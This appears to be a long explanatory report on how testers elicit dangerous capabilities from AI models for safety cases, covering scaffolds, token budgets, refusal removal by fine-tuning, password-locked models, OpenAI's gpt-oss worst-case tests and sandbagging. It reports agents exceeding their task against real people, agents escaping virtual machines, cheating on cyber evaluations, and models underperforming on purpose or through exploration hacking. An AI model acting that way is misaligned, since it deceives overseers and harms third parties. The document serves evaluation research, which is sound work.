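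The detection rate also changes as models improve. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which tests estimate the highest level of danger a system can reach. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance that they show a system has passed a threshold is 1 − e^(−kg), where k is the tests' sensitivity and g is how far the system is past the threshold. The chance is zero at the threshold itself. If it is 50% one step beyond, it is 75% two steps beyond and 88% three steps beyond. A developer that waits for a positive result will therefore tend to get it late. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the sensitivity of real tests will usually be difficult to measure, and real dangers may not fit on a single scale.

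### Why testers need an advantage over later users

Testers have far less time and far fewer people than the public will have after release, so they need to get more out of each attempt. They can have three main advantages:

- No refusals. Testers can use a helpful-only model, while customers have to find a way around the refusals. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) notes that developers may train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, so a version without refusals may not exist unless the developer makes one for testing.
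- Access to fine-tuning. Testers can train the model directly on the dangerous task, while most customers can only send it prompts.
- Expert time. Testers can include specialists who work on one attack full-time and know how the developer built the model.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls for elicitation to match the effort a motivated bad actor would make, including fine-tuning, prompting and extra computing power when the model runs. Testers may have three advantages over an attacker: a model without refusals, the ability to fine-tune it, and expert time. An attacker who steals the weights can easily remove refusals and can also fine-tune the model, so testers might keep only the advantage in expert time.

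A small team cannot make as many attempts as millions of users. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluations at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Most of those queries are harmless, so it is fairer to compare the red team with the people who want to cause harm, who make far fewer attempts. The team also needs fewer attempts if each one is more likely to succeed than an attacker's. If each were 100 times as likely to succeed, 299 failures would limit the testers' success rate to 1% and the attacker's to 0.01%. Without that advantage, a 0.01% limit would take about 30,000 failures. But the developer would need evidence that the advantage is that large and that it holds against the most skilled attackers.

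The objection is harder to answer when it concerns ideas, because harmless users have new ideas too. If one of them publishes a better scaffold, attackers can copy it. A red team that finished before then tested a weaker system than attackers can now build.

Redwood Research replies that the developer should watch for better methods and test again as they appear. The red team can read the same published research as the attackers and use it in the next round of tests, so it does not have to be cleverer than the whole community of users. The developer then claims only that nobody can get dangerous help from the model with the methods known at the last test, rather than that nobody ever will.

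This reply works only if the developer learns of new methods and acts on them in time. A red team cannot copy a method that an attacker keeps secret. A developer that re-tests every six months may leave a dangerous model available for nearly that long. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that a technique discovered after wide release could show that the model was released without sufficient safeguards. It also acknowledges, much as Barnett and Thiergart do, that elicitation has no clear stopping point.

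Re-testing a model or withdrawing it is of little use once its weights are public or stolen. For such a model, the developer has to allow in advance for elicitation methods better than any it can test.

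## Elicitation by prompting, scaffolding and larger budgets

Testers can improve their chance of finding a capability without training the model further. They can reword the prompt, give the model better tools, help it keep track of a long task or let it work for longer. Attackers can do the same, even if they can only access the model through its developer's servers, so an inability argument has to account for any capability these methods might add.

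### The working loop

METR (2024), a research organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, published guidelines that turn this work into a loop. Testers split their tasks into a development set, which they may study as closely as they like, and a held-out set, which they keep for the end. Then they do the following:

1. Build the best scaffold they can. At a minimum, the model must be able to reason step by step, use a command line and see the output, and carry on with tasks too long for its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.
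2. Run the model on the development tasks.
3. Read the transcripts, which record everything the model wrote and did, and work out why each failed attempt failed.
4. Fix what a better setup can fix, then go back to step 2.
5. Run the model on the held-out tasks and report the score.

How far the final score can be trusted depends largely on how failures are sorted in step 3. METR calls a failure spurious if it has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are a software bug that cuts off the instructions, a refusal, or a habit of submitting unchecked answers with plenty of budget left. A failure is real if it has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. METR calls a failure a tradeoff if the fix would help on some tasks and hurt on others. For example, a model might check each step so carefully that it runs out of budget, but telling it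 to hurry would cause mistakes on other tasks.

Spurious failures keep happening in the same direction, and an attentive person who knows nothing about the subject can spot and correct them. For example, a model that always underestimates how hard its tasks are has a bad habit that a line in the prompt might fix. If it underestimated some tasks and overestimated others, it would be poor at judging difficulty.

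Testers keep repairing spurious failures even on the held-out tasks. They can fix the fault and rerun the task, patch over it and continue, or count the attempt as a success. They do this because the aim is to find the most the model can do, and a failure caused by a truncated instruction, for example, doesn't show that. Real failures still count as failures.

The rule leaves testers a lot of discretion, and a company hoping for a low score could abuse it by labelling convenient failures as real. METR therefore suggests that a third party read the transcripts and check that every counted failure comes with an explanation. If the score drops noticeably after testers exclude or repeat some runs, METR treats this as evidence of gaming. Low scores on easy tasks are another warning sign, because they suggest a fault in the setup. Large swings on a single task, such as scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and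 8 out of 10, are also a warning sign.

Evaluators also need to read the transcripts of successful attempts, because a model that reaches the answer by cheating may not have the skill the task is meant to test. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Following the loop carefully doesn't establish that a model is incapable. METR counts a failure as real even if a more sophisticated scaffold would have prevented it, provided that scaffold would take a lot of work to find or build. A "real" failure is therefore one for which the testers saw no easy fix, and an attacker with more time might find a harder one. In its *autonomy evals guide*, METR hopes that a small, experienced team can do the whole job within a month, and concedes that misclassified failures can push the result in either direction. METR had not yet run a full evaluation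 this way when it published the guidelines, and called them "reasoned guesses".

### Held-out tasks and fixed budgets

Suppose a team tries 20 scaffolds on the same 20 development tasks, and each scaffold has a true success rate of 30%. The best scaffold will probably score close to 50% by luck alone. Reporting that score would overstate the scaffold's performance, which would be about 30% on fresh tasks.

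AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments guards against this kind of error. Its researchers first establish a baseline and run a pilot study, and they take care to keep test material out of development. They also record the methods that did not help, so that colleagues do not waste time on them.

Tuning a scaffold too closely to the development tasks can inflate a model's score, making it look more dangerous than it is. It can also make the model look safer than it is, because the scaffold may do worse on other tasks than a plainer one. If testers suspect the scaffold is overtuned, METR recommends also testing a less closely tuned version.

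Scores also depend on the budget, which testers usually measure in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. If one scaffold scores higher than another but uses ten times as many tokens, the higher score does not show that it is better designed. Comparisons between models have the same problem. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable, but acknowledges that the cap lowers success rates. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) instead compares security agents at several fixed cost levels.

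A fixed budget therefore lets evaluators compare models. But an inability argument depends on how good a model could get, and an attacker has no reason to stay within that budget.

### Prompts and tools

Prompting is the elicitation method that takes the least effort. AISI's researchers ask the model to plan its strategy, break the task into parts or reason step by step, and they try to exhaust such techniques before settling on a score. Many apparent failures occur because the model lacks basic information, such as today's date, how the scaffold works, or what language models tend to be good and bad at.

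METR treats a failure as spurious if the missing information would help on every task and fits into a single piece of text, which testers should then add. It treats the failure as real if the model needs a hint that applies only to one task. Worked examples in a prompt require the same judgement. An example that shows the format of an answer is fair, but one that contains the method may supply the capability, as the French–English dictionary did in Greenblatt and colleagues' illustration.

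Tools can improve a model's performance much more than prompt wording can. Barnett and Thiergart cite a jump from 5% to 71% for GPT-4 Turbo, which came with a new scaffold. AISI considered scaffolds important enough to announce a bounty for them in November 2024. But models don't always use the tools they are given. METR describes agents that fetch web pages through the command line even though they have a proper browser, and counts this as a spurious failure.

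Some models can now build part of the scaffold themselves. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests machine reasoning, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, where it could write and run code while playing unfamiliar puzzle games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model created a new set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program for navigation, then added one for combat, one that modelled the patrols, and one that checked its predictions against what happened.

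Letting a model run code to build its own scaffolding moves part of the work from the testers to the model. It falls short of an automated search, in which software would propose many scaffolds, test them all and keep the best. A tester who does not allow the model to run code may miss whatever it could have built.

### Memory, and two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A long task soon outgrows the context window, so the scaffold determines what the model keeps. One common method is compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the record with the model's own summary. Testers can easily get this wrong without noticing.

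The games Astra played come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzles without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, and they score higher if they use fewer moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games, which puzzled the company because the model had beaten commercial video games. OpenAI's researchers read the transcripts and found that the official scaffold, or harness, discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and used compaction, the score rose to 38.3% and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

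This was METR's loop in practice, and it found a spurious failure. The fix added no information about the puzzles. OpenAI investigated because the low score was surprising. A company has less reason to investigate a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities, because it wants the score to be low.

The gap was much larger for Astra. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reported on 3 September 2026 that the model's best score was 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize ran both tests on a separate, semi-private set of games. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction.

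Those two figures come from different reasoning settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize published the results for every setting:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

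At the same reasoning setting, the gap between the two harnesses ranges from 36 to about 80 percentage points. Astra did better with no reasoning on the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting, so the gain did not come from spending more. On the Standard harness, low reasoning did worse than none, and a tester who tried only low reasoning would have reported 17.5%. METR's advice to run several versions of a setup and keep the best is meant to prevent such mistakes.

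The higher score is the relevant one for an inability argument. Astra could already solve these games, but the Standard harness kept most testers from seeing the full extent of that ability. An attacker would not need inside knowledge to get around this limit, because OpenAI uses both features in its own products and recommends them to outside developers who build on its models. A safety test without them could easily measure a weaker system than the one customers have.

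The Standard harness did, however, serve ARC Prize's purpose of comparing models under identical, minimal conditions. Press coverage mixed up the two measurements. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch report compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so much of the apparent leap still came from the newer model.

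A low score does not always mean that a better harness would produce a high one, either. Sol reached only 38.3% with both features switched on, though on the public games, while Astra reached 99.9% with much the same features. The better harness helped Astra much more than Sol, and nobody could have predicted that from the low scores alone. The games are also closed puzzles with fixed rules, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how much a harness would add in a laboratory or a cyberattack. Because Astra's score was already so close to 100%, the test could not show whether a still better harness would have helped.

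Nothing in these results suggests that Astra was deliberately underperforming. Anyone who used the wrong harness missed the capability, which can happen without the model intending it.

### Repeated attempts and parallel agents

Even a model that usually fails will probably succeed at least once if it can try often enough. Whether testers should count that success depends on whether the attacker could recognise it. Someone breaking into a computer knows when they are in, but someone following a laboratory protocol may not find out for weeks that a step was wrong.

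The forum checklist *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that testers count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, when the threat involves repeated attempts. For other threats, it suggests generating several answers and using some method to choose one without seeing the answer key. The second approach gives a lower score when the method is unreliable, and attackers often can't choose reliably either.

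Repetition can also happen within one attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) allowed models to submit an answer up to 999 times, refining it or trying a different approach between submissions. Models can get stuck in this setup, so a second model ended the run after three or more consecutive submissions that meant the same thing.

Testers can also run many copies of a model at once, either as separate attempts or as a team whose members criticise each other's work. Separate attempts help when the model sometimes gets off to a lucky start, but they do little for a task that needs a long chain of steps. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI describes a simulated network attack that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, so six attempts at 5 million tokens each would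 probably all have failed, even though they would use as many tokens in total as one attempt that could succeed.

### How much budget is enough

Until late 2025, testers could reasonably use small token budgets because most models got stuck early and wasted any extra tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, found that models released in or after November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when it raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

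AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a little over five points per doubling, so gaining another five points would require a budget of 100 million tokens. Each further gain of that size would take twice as many additional tokens as the one before.

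Even a run at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, the novice attacker in the hacking safety case, who has $1,000, could pay for about 100 runs. Testers spend more because they need to run many tasks several times each.

AISI cautioned that these results came only from cyber tasks, that the samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely, and that it could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. Work by METR also suggested that the pattern might not hold for all software engineering.

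In a broader study that summer, AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two sets of software tasks by about 25%. Larger budgets of up to 5 million tokens improved performance on mathematics and academic questions by about 22%. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit. If so, a small budget is a more serious flaw in a hacking test than in a test of medical advice, though AISI still considers it an open question exactly which tasks benefit from more tokens.

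The study also found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take. A task that takes a human a minute needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task needs millions, and a week-long task needs billions. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for serious harm. AISI expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated reliability. At 80% reliability, the horizon of the leading models on its cyber tasks rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The budget also changes how fast models appear to improve, which matters for forecasts.

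Larger budgets raise scores only up to a point. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by the governance team at MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, found diminishing returns, and plateaus in every period it examined. But it also found that larger models gain more from each extra token on long, hard tasks, so a plateau measured on last year's model is poor evidence about this year's model.

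Testers can check for a plateau by running a model at several budgets, as AISI now does, and reporting how the score changes. If the score is still rising when the test stops, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, performance was still climbing at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to improve further with more. Irregular proposes also calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. This falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail. An attacker who wants value for money would choose the budget where the cost per success is lowest, but one who needs only a single success may spend far more.

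A flat curve is still evidence about only one setup. More tokens would not have restored the reasoning that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded. Mythos Preview failed an attack simulation focused on industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the office-computer part of the network, so AISI noted that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

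### The cost of realistic tests

Better elicitation also makes the test itself more dangerous. Testers who give a model with no refusals good tools, a large budget and an instruction to attack something have built a system close to the one that the safety case is meant to rule out.

AISI ran into this problem in 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had tested models under "deliberately permissive conditions", with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. This was reasonable, since real attackers have internet access. In a small number of runs, however, agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people and organisations.

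AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in response. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, lists three changes: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments. AISI could then resume most of its evaluation work.

An agent without the live internet has fewer tools than the attacker it stands in for, so its failure is weaker evidence of inability. How much weaker depends on the task. A copy of a vulnerable network may serve as well as a real one, but a website that decides whether to let a new customer open an account is harder to fake. Opening an account was the proxy task in Clymer and colleagues' example of a self-supporting AI. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI,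 after incidents of its own, built an offline collection of saved web pages for its agents and considers the live internet unnecessary for "most evaluation". The remaining evaluations may include the ones that dangerous-capability testers most need.

Pauses also directly affect the inability argument when a developer relies on repeated testing. While the riskiest evaluations are on hold, users can keep improving their scaffolds and nobody is measuring the result. Isolation does not completely remove the danger either. Agents that OpenAI used to attack its own offline environment found flaws that let them escape the virtual machines meant to contain them, and the company had to fix these too.

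## Elicitation by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, unlike prompts, tools and larger budgets, and can bring out abilities that the testers' prompts miss. Two of the six premises of the standard inability argument depend on fine-tuning. Testers can train away a model's refusals, train it on demonstrations, or train it on scores for its own attempts. All of these methods can also teach the model something new, so testers have to work out how much of a higher score comes from abilities it already had.

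### Training away refusals

To make a helpful-only model, testers start with requests that the model refuses. They can train it on answers that comply, which is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or reward it for complying, which is reinforcement learning (RL). They then check that it has stopped refusing and rerun the dangerous-capability tests.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) shows how much capability refusals can hide. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, studied gpt-oss-120b when the company was about to publish its weights. The model scored zero on a set of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. After training that rewarded it for answering and extra training in biology, it scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%.

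Training a model not to refuse should teach it very little, because the examples can show it complying without containing dangerous knowledge. The greater risk is that the training damages the model, causing it to fail later tests it could otherwise have passed. Testers can check for this damage by running ordinary benchmarks before and after the training. Wallace and colleagues reduced refusals of unsafe prompts to almost zero while maintaining the model's performance on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

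Attackers can do the same to any model with public weights, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns.

### Training on demonstrations

Some models comply with a request and still do it badly. Testers can then use SFT to show them what a good answer looks like:

1. Collect tasks with good answers, written by experts or by a stronger model.
2. Set some tasks aside for the final test.
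3. Train the model to reproduce the answers to the rest, often going over the same few examples many times.
4. Test it on the tasks set aside.

Fine-tuning a model on demonstrations can reveal an ability that it has but does not use by default. For example, a model trained on a lot of mediocre code may write mediocre code until a few good examples make clear what the testers want. The method is limited by the quality of the demonstrations and by the model's ability to imitate them.

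### Training on scored attempts

RL needs no example answers. Testers give the model tasks whose results they can score, let it make many attempts, and adjust it to make attempts like the best ones more likely. They repeat this until the score stops rising, then test the model on new tasks. This can bring out methods that no demonstrator knows, but it works only if the model sometimes succeeds by itself.

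A model that never succeeds at a task learns nothing useful from training on its own best answers. In a simple version of this training that Greenblatt and colleagues used, the model attempted 640 problems in each round, the researchers kept the 64 best answers, and the model trained on those. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, about six of the 640 answers are correct, and all six are among the 64 kept. The model then trains on a set in which roughly 10% of answers are correct, and it improves from there. If it succeeds 0.1% of the time, a round has about a 53% chance of containing no correct answer, in which case the 64 answers kept are a random selection of failures.

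### Revealing a capability or teaching one

Suppose a model's score on a dangerous task rises from 10% to 60% after fine-tuning. Testers can check in several ways whether the model had the ability before.

The number of examples used in SFT helps show whether training elicited an existing skill or taught a new one. A single worked program cannot teach a model to program, so if one demonstration produces most of the gain, the model almost certainly had the skill already. A score that climbs slowly over thousands of examples looks more like learning. The number of examples is less informative for RL, because a model can learn a new skill by practising.

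Testers can also hold out tasks of a different type. If algebra demonstrations raise a model's geometry score, the gain did not come from teaching it geometry. New tasks of the same type are a weaker check, since the examples may have taught the model a method that works on all tasks of that type.

A third check is to give a weaker model the same training. If the weaker model also rises to 60%, the training data probably supplied the skill. If it reaches only 12%, something in the stronger model must account for the difference, though that could be an ability to learn faster rather than a skill it already had.

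Whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it matters mainly for a model that customers can only prompt, because counting an ability that testers taught it would overstate the risk. Fine-tuning can also test whether a developer has removed dangerous knowledge from a model. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that common techniques can recover such knowledge from models of biological data.

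### Recovering abilities that researchers had hidden

Testers normally don't know the full extent of a model's ability, so they can't say how much of it a method has recovered. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by testing models in which they had hidden abilities. They trained models with about 7 billion weights to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when the password was missing or wrong. They then tried to recover the good answers without using the password.

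The locked models worked on five tasks:

- writing code
- solving mathematics problems
- explaining the mistake in a faulty program
- answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge
- a toy task of applying simple functions one after another

On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, while MMLU took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a multiple-choice answer gives the model less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. On the faulty programs, even many demonstrations left a large gap, probably because the model could not imitate the reference explanations well.

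Demonstrations in one subject also unlocked performance in others. Training on 512 examples from one subject usually recovered about as much performance as training on 512 examples from all subjects, although on MMLU the result varied with the subject. This held even when each subject had its own password, but those locks were weaker to begin with. This is encouraging for a developer who has demonstrations for only some dangerous tasks, such as the developer in Redwood Research's collusion example. However, the models had learned a single, simple rule for when to underperform, and training that breaks such a rule in one subject may well break it everywhere.

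When the researchers could score answers but had no demonstrations, RL still recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining mistakes. Its success depended heavily on how good the locked model's answers were at the start. RL did much worse in mathematics, where the imitated model was very weak, because the locked model seldom produced a correct solution to learn from. The simple version of RL also ran for 50 rounds and needed 32,000 scored answers, whereas one good demonstration had often been enough. Training first on a few mediocre demonstrations often helped RL reach a high score in fewer steps.

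Mediocre demonstrations alone were a poor substitute for good ones. When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models became better than Llama 7B but often remained far below their real ability, even with more demonstrations. Anthropic had used a similar method to test its Claude 3 models for dangerous hacking and weapons abilities, fine-tuning them on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that such a test is weaker evidence than it appears.

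They also fine-tuned the models on the weak model's bad answers to check whether any training at all would disturb the lock. Scores rose slightly on two of the four main tasks. This increase was too small to explain the gains from good demonstrations, but part of those gains was evidently a side effect of the training itself.

The main difficulty with using locked models to estimate a detection rate is that the lock may be unusually easy to break. For most tasks, the researchers first trained a copy of the model to do well, then trained the locked model to imitate that copy whenever it saw the password. This may have made the hidden ability easier to bring out than a naturally hidden one. In the toy task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked afterwards, though the models locked from the start also recovered eventually. Greenblatt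 and colleagues consider their results less informative about ordinary elicitation failures than about deliberate ones, because a good answer may be much less familiar to a model that has never had reason to give it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) adds that hidden abilities may be easier to elicit from locked models than from models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning.

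### Prompting and steering against fine-tuning

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) built a stronger password lock and compared fine-tuning with less resource-intensive methods. Ordinary password-locking trains a model to produce different words when the password is missing. The new lock adds a technique called circuit-breaking. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which uses the same two kinds of locked model, circuit-breaking trains the model's internal representations to differ as well.

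Hofstätter and colleagues found that on multiple-choice questions, prompting could recover the real ability of models with either lock, but activation steering, which pushes a model's internal state in a chosen direction while it runs, could not. On a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability hidden by the stronger lock. The results also suggested that combining techniques works better than using one alone.

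Developers who test mainly with multiple-choice questions may overestimate how well prompting elicits a model's capabilities. Prompting looked sufficient on those questions but failed on the coding task, which was closer to real work. A tester who relied on prompting because it had recovered everything on the multiple-choice questions would have wrongly concluded that the model could not write the code.

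Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever testers have the access it requires. Many outside testers lack that access, but they can still try prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer. In the 2026 study of attention heads, prefilling recovered part of the suppressed ability without demonstrations or training. It is a useful check, but a lack of improvement is little evidence that the model lacks the ability.

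### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Researchers can use locked models to test whether a method recovers a known ability. A developer that wants to publish a model's weights has to answer the harder question of how dangerous someone else could make the model. Wallace and colleagues tried to answer it for gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025 by fine-tuning the model as an attacker might.

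OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, strong RL software, a way to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but who could not have built a model of this quality from scratch. OpenAI used its own RL methods to simulate this attacker. It trained away the model's refusals, then trained one version for biology, with a web browser, and another for hacking, with a command line and a browser.

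A model reaches OpenAI's High capability threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The researchers compared the fine-tuned models with OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below High, and with three open-weight models from other companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

Fine-tuning raised the model's scores substantially on many biology tests, partly because it stopped refusing. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own four tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. The researchers added training data for its weakest skill, finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, but it still fell short of human experts. Taking the most common answer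 from several copies of the model did not help.

**Hacking.** The researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag exercises and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. The gain on that test was small enough to be noise, and the fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3. No model, including o3, could complete any of five simulated network attacks without help. Supervised fine-tuning on another model's successful attempts, and having the model choose the best of several possible next steps, added no more than four points.

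Repeated attempts were more promising for an attacker. The researchers estimated that with 367 tries at each one, the model would solve 75% of the professional exercises at least once. A well-funded group searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many tries, but on a live system they would attract attention.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI published the weights, having also judged that the release would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, because on most tests at least one existing model was at or near the same level.

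The study is better evidence than an ordinary test of the finished model, but its conclusion in biology depends heavily on one skill. METR (2025), which reviewed the method for OpenAI under a nondisclosure agreement, noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on every biology test but one of the four, ProtocolQA, which tests finding mistakes in protocols. The model's performance below o3 was therefore reassuring mainly because o3 was weak at this skill. METR urged OpenAI to train the model on data more like ProtocolQA, and OpenAI did so. METR also asked for clear criteria for what would count as High. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance but did not share them, so an outsider cannot tell how close the model came.

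The weakness in the hacking evaluation is how Wallace and colleagues interpreted the model's failures. The model lost track of time limits, made errors in calling its tools, gave up on promising approaches and guessed at answers. The researchers treat these as failures of general ability, which more training on hacking would not be expected to fix. But they resemble the failures that METR's guidelines call spurious, which a better prompt or scaffold can sometimes correct. The researchers used simple scaffolds and acknowledge that more elaborate ones have improved results elsewhere. The SFT and RL results therefore show only that extra training added little with the simple scaffolds.

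The comparison with other open-weight models was also biased, but toward caution. OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model, so it probably underestimated the others and overstated how much gpt-oss would add. Judging a release by what it adds is a larger problem. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach High without any one looking like a significant step.

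This kind of test is now expected. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. It also lists other ways to modify published weights, such as merging two models or editing one directly, most of which OpenAI's study did not cover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* considers it still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) stresses that nobody can reverse a release, so a mistake would be permanent.

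### What a failure after fine-tuning leaves open

Good training tasks are scarce because specialists have to write them, and testers can't use the same task for both training and the final test. OpenAI's hacking exercises included plenty of cryptography but no real, previously unknown software flaws. An attacker who cares about a single skill may collect better data for it than a developer that has to cover a whole field. Some harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, and Wallace and colleagues think that further training on documents OpenAI had filtered out might add more capability than RL did.

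Expense limits both the testers and the attackers they imitate. A developer needs a separate training run for each danger, and a test with a budget in the millions represents only some of the possible attackers. METR notes that OpenAI's imagined attacker excluded better-funded groups, such as a biology company that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the result. Results also depend on the testers' skill. Greenblatt and colleagues had trouble getting PPO, a standard RL algorithm, to work, and a less careful team might have reported that RL could not elicit the ability.

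The Llama 7B result supports Redwood Research's concern that weak demonstrators can limit a model's performance. A developer using human experts as demonstrators could have the same problem without knowing it, because it would have no password to show what the model can do. RL might not fix this, because a model can defeat it by avoiding good attempts, which is called exploration hacking.

SFT is also difficult because many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a demonstration has to supply that reasoning or leave it out. If the reasoning comes from a person or another model, the model being trained may imitate it badly. Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss rewrite its demonstrations in its own words to reduce this mismatch, and still saw no improvement. If the demonstration contains only the final answer, the model practises answering without the reasoning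 it would use in an attack.

Today a tester can read a model's reasoning and try to write similar demonstrations. Future models may reason in a private shorthand, or in internal states that never become words, and nobody could write a demonstration of that reasoning. RL avoids this problem because it requires only a way to score the result, but many of the tasks that worry developers, such as persuading an employee or planning a months-long project, have no result that software can score quickly.

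## Models that underperform on purpose

A model that sandbags, or underperforms on purpose, can keep its scores low despite prompting, scaffolding and RL. Anyone who makes an inability argument therefore has to explain why the model's low scores don't come from sandbagging.

A model may underperform because its developer wants it to. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), Tice, Kreer and colleagues point out that developers have a motive to understate what their models can do if strong results would bring restrictions. Developers could also cause sandbagging by accident. For example, training that removes a model's open refusals might leave it giving deliberately poor answers instead.

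A model might also underperform because of its own goals or inclinations. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports two explanations that Anthropic considers possible. The model might underperform in order to be deployed or face less monitoring, or because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly. That reluctance could lower its score on a test of deception. Google's safety case for its Gemini models relies partly on tests of stealth, so a model that avoids deceiving people could be wrongly judged incapable of it.

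### Why sandbagging is worse than ordinary under-elicitation

A clumsy browser lowers a model's score on harmless web tasks as well as dangerous ones, so testers may notice the fault on the harmless ones. A model that sandbags only on the dangerous tasks gives no such warning. Testers can also measure how much ordinary elicitation raised earlier models' scores and allow for a similar gap in the next model. That doesn't work for a model that underperforms on purpose, because the gap can be any size. More capable models are probably also better at recognising tests and at failing convincingly, so the problem is likely to be worst near a capability threshold.

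Extra effort also helps less when a model may underperform on purpose. In the earlier example, a reviewer was 30% sure that a model was capable, and the model's failure on a test with a 95% detection rate reduced this to 2%. If one capable model in ten would hold back successfully, the detection rate falls to 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%, and the reviewer should still be about 6% sure that the model is capable. Better scaffolds and larger budgets can't bring that figure below about 4%, because even a test that catches every capable model that tries will miss the one in ten that successfully holds back.

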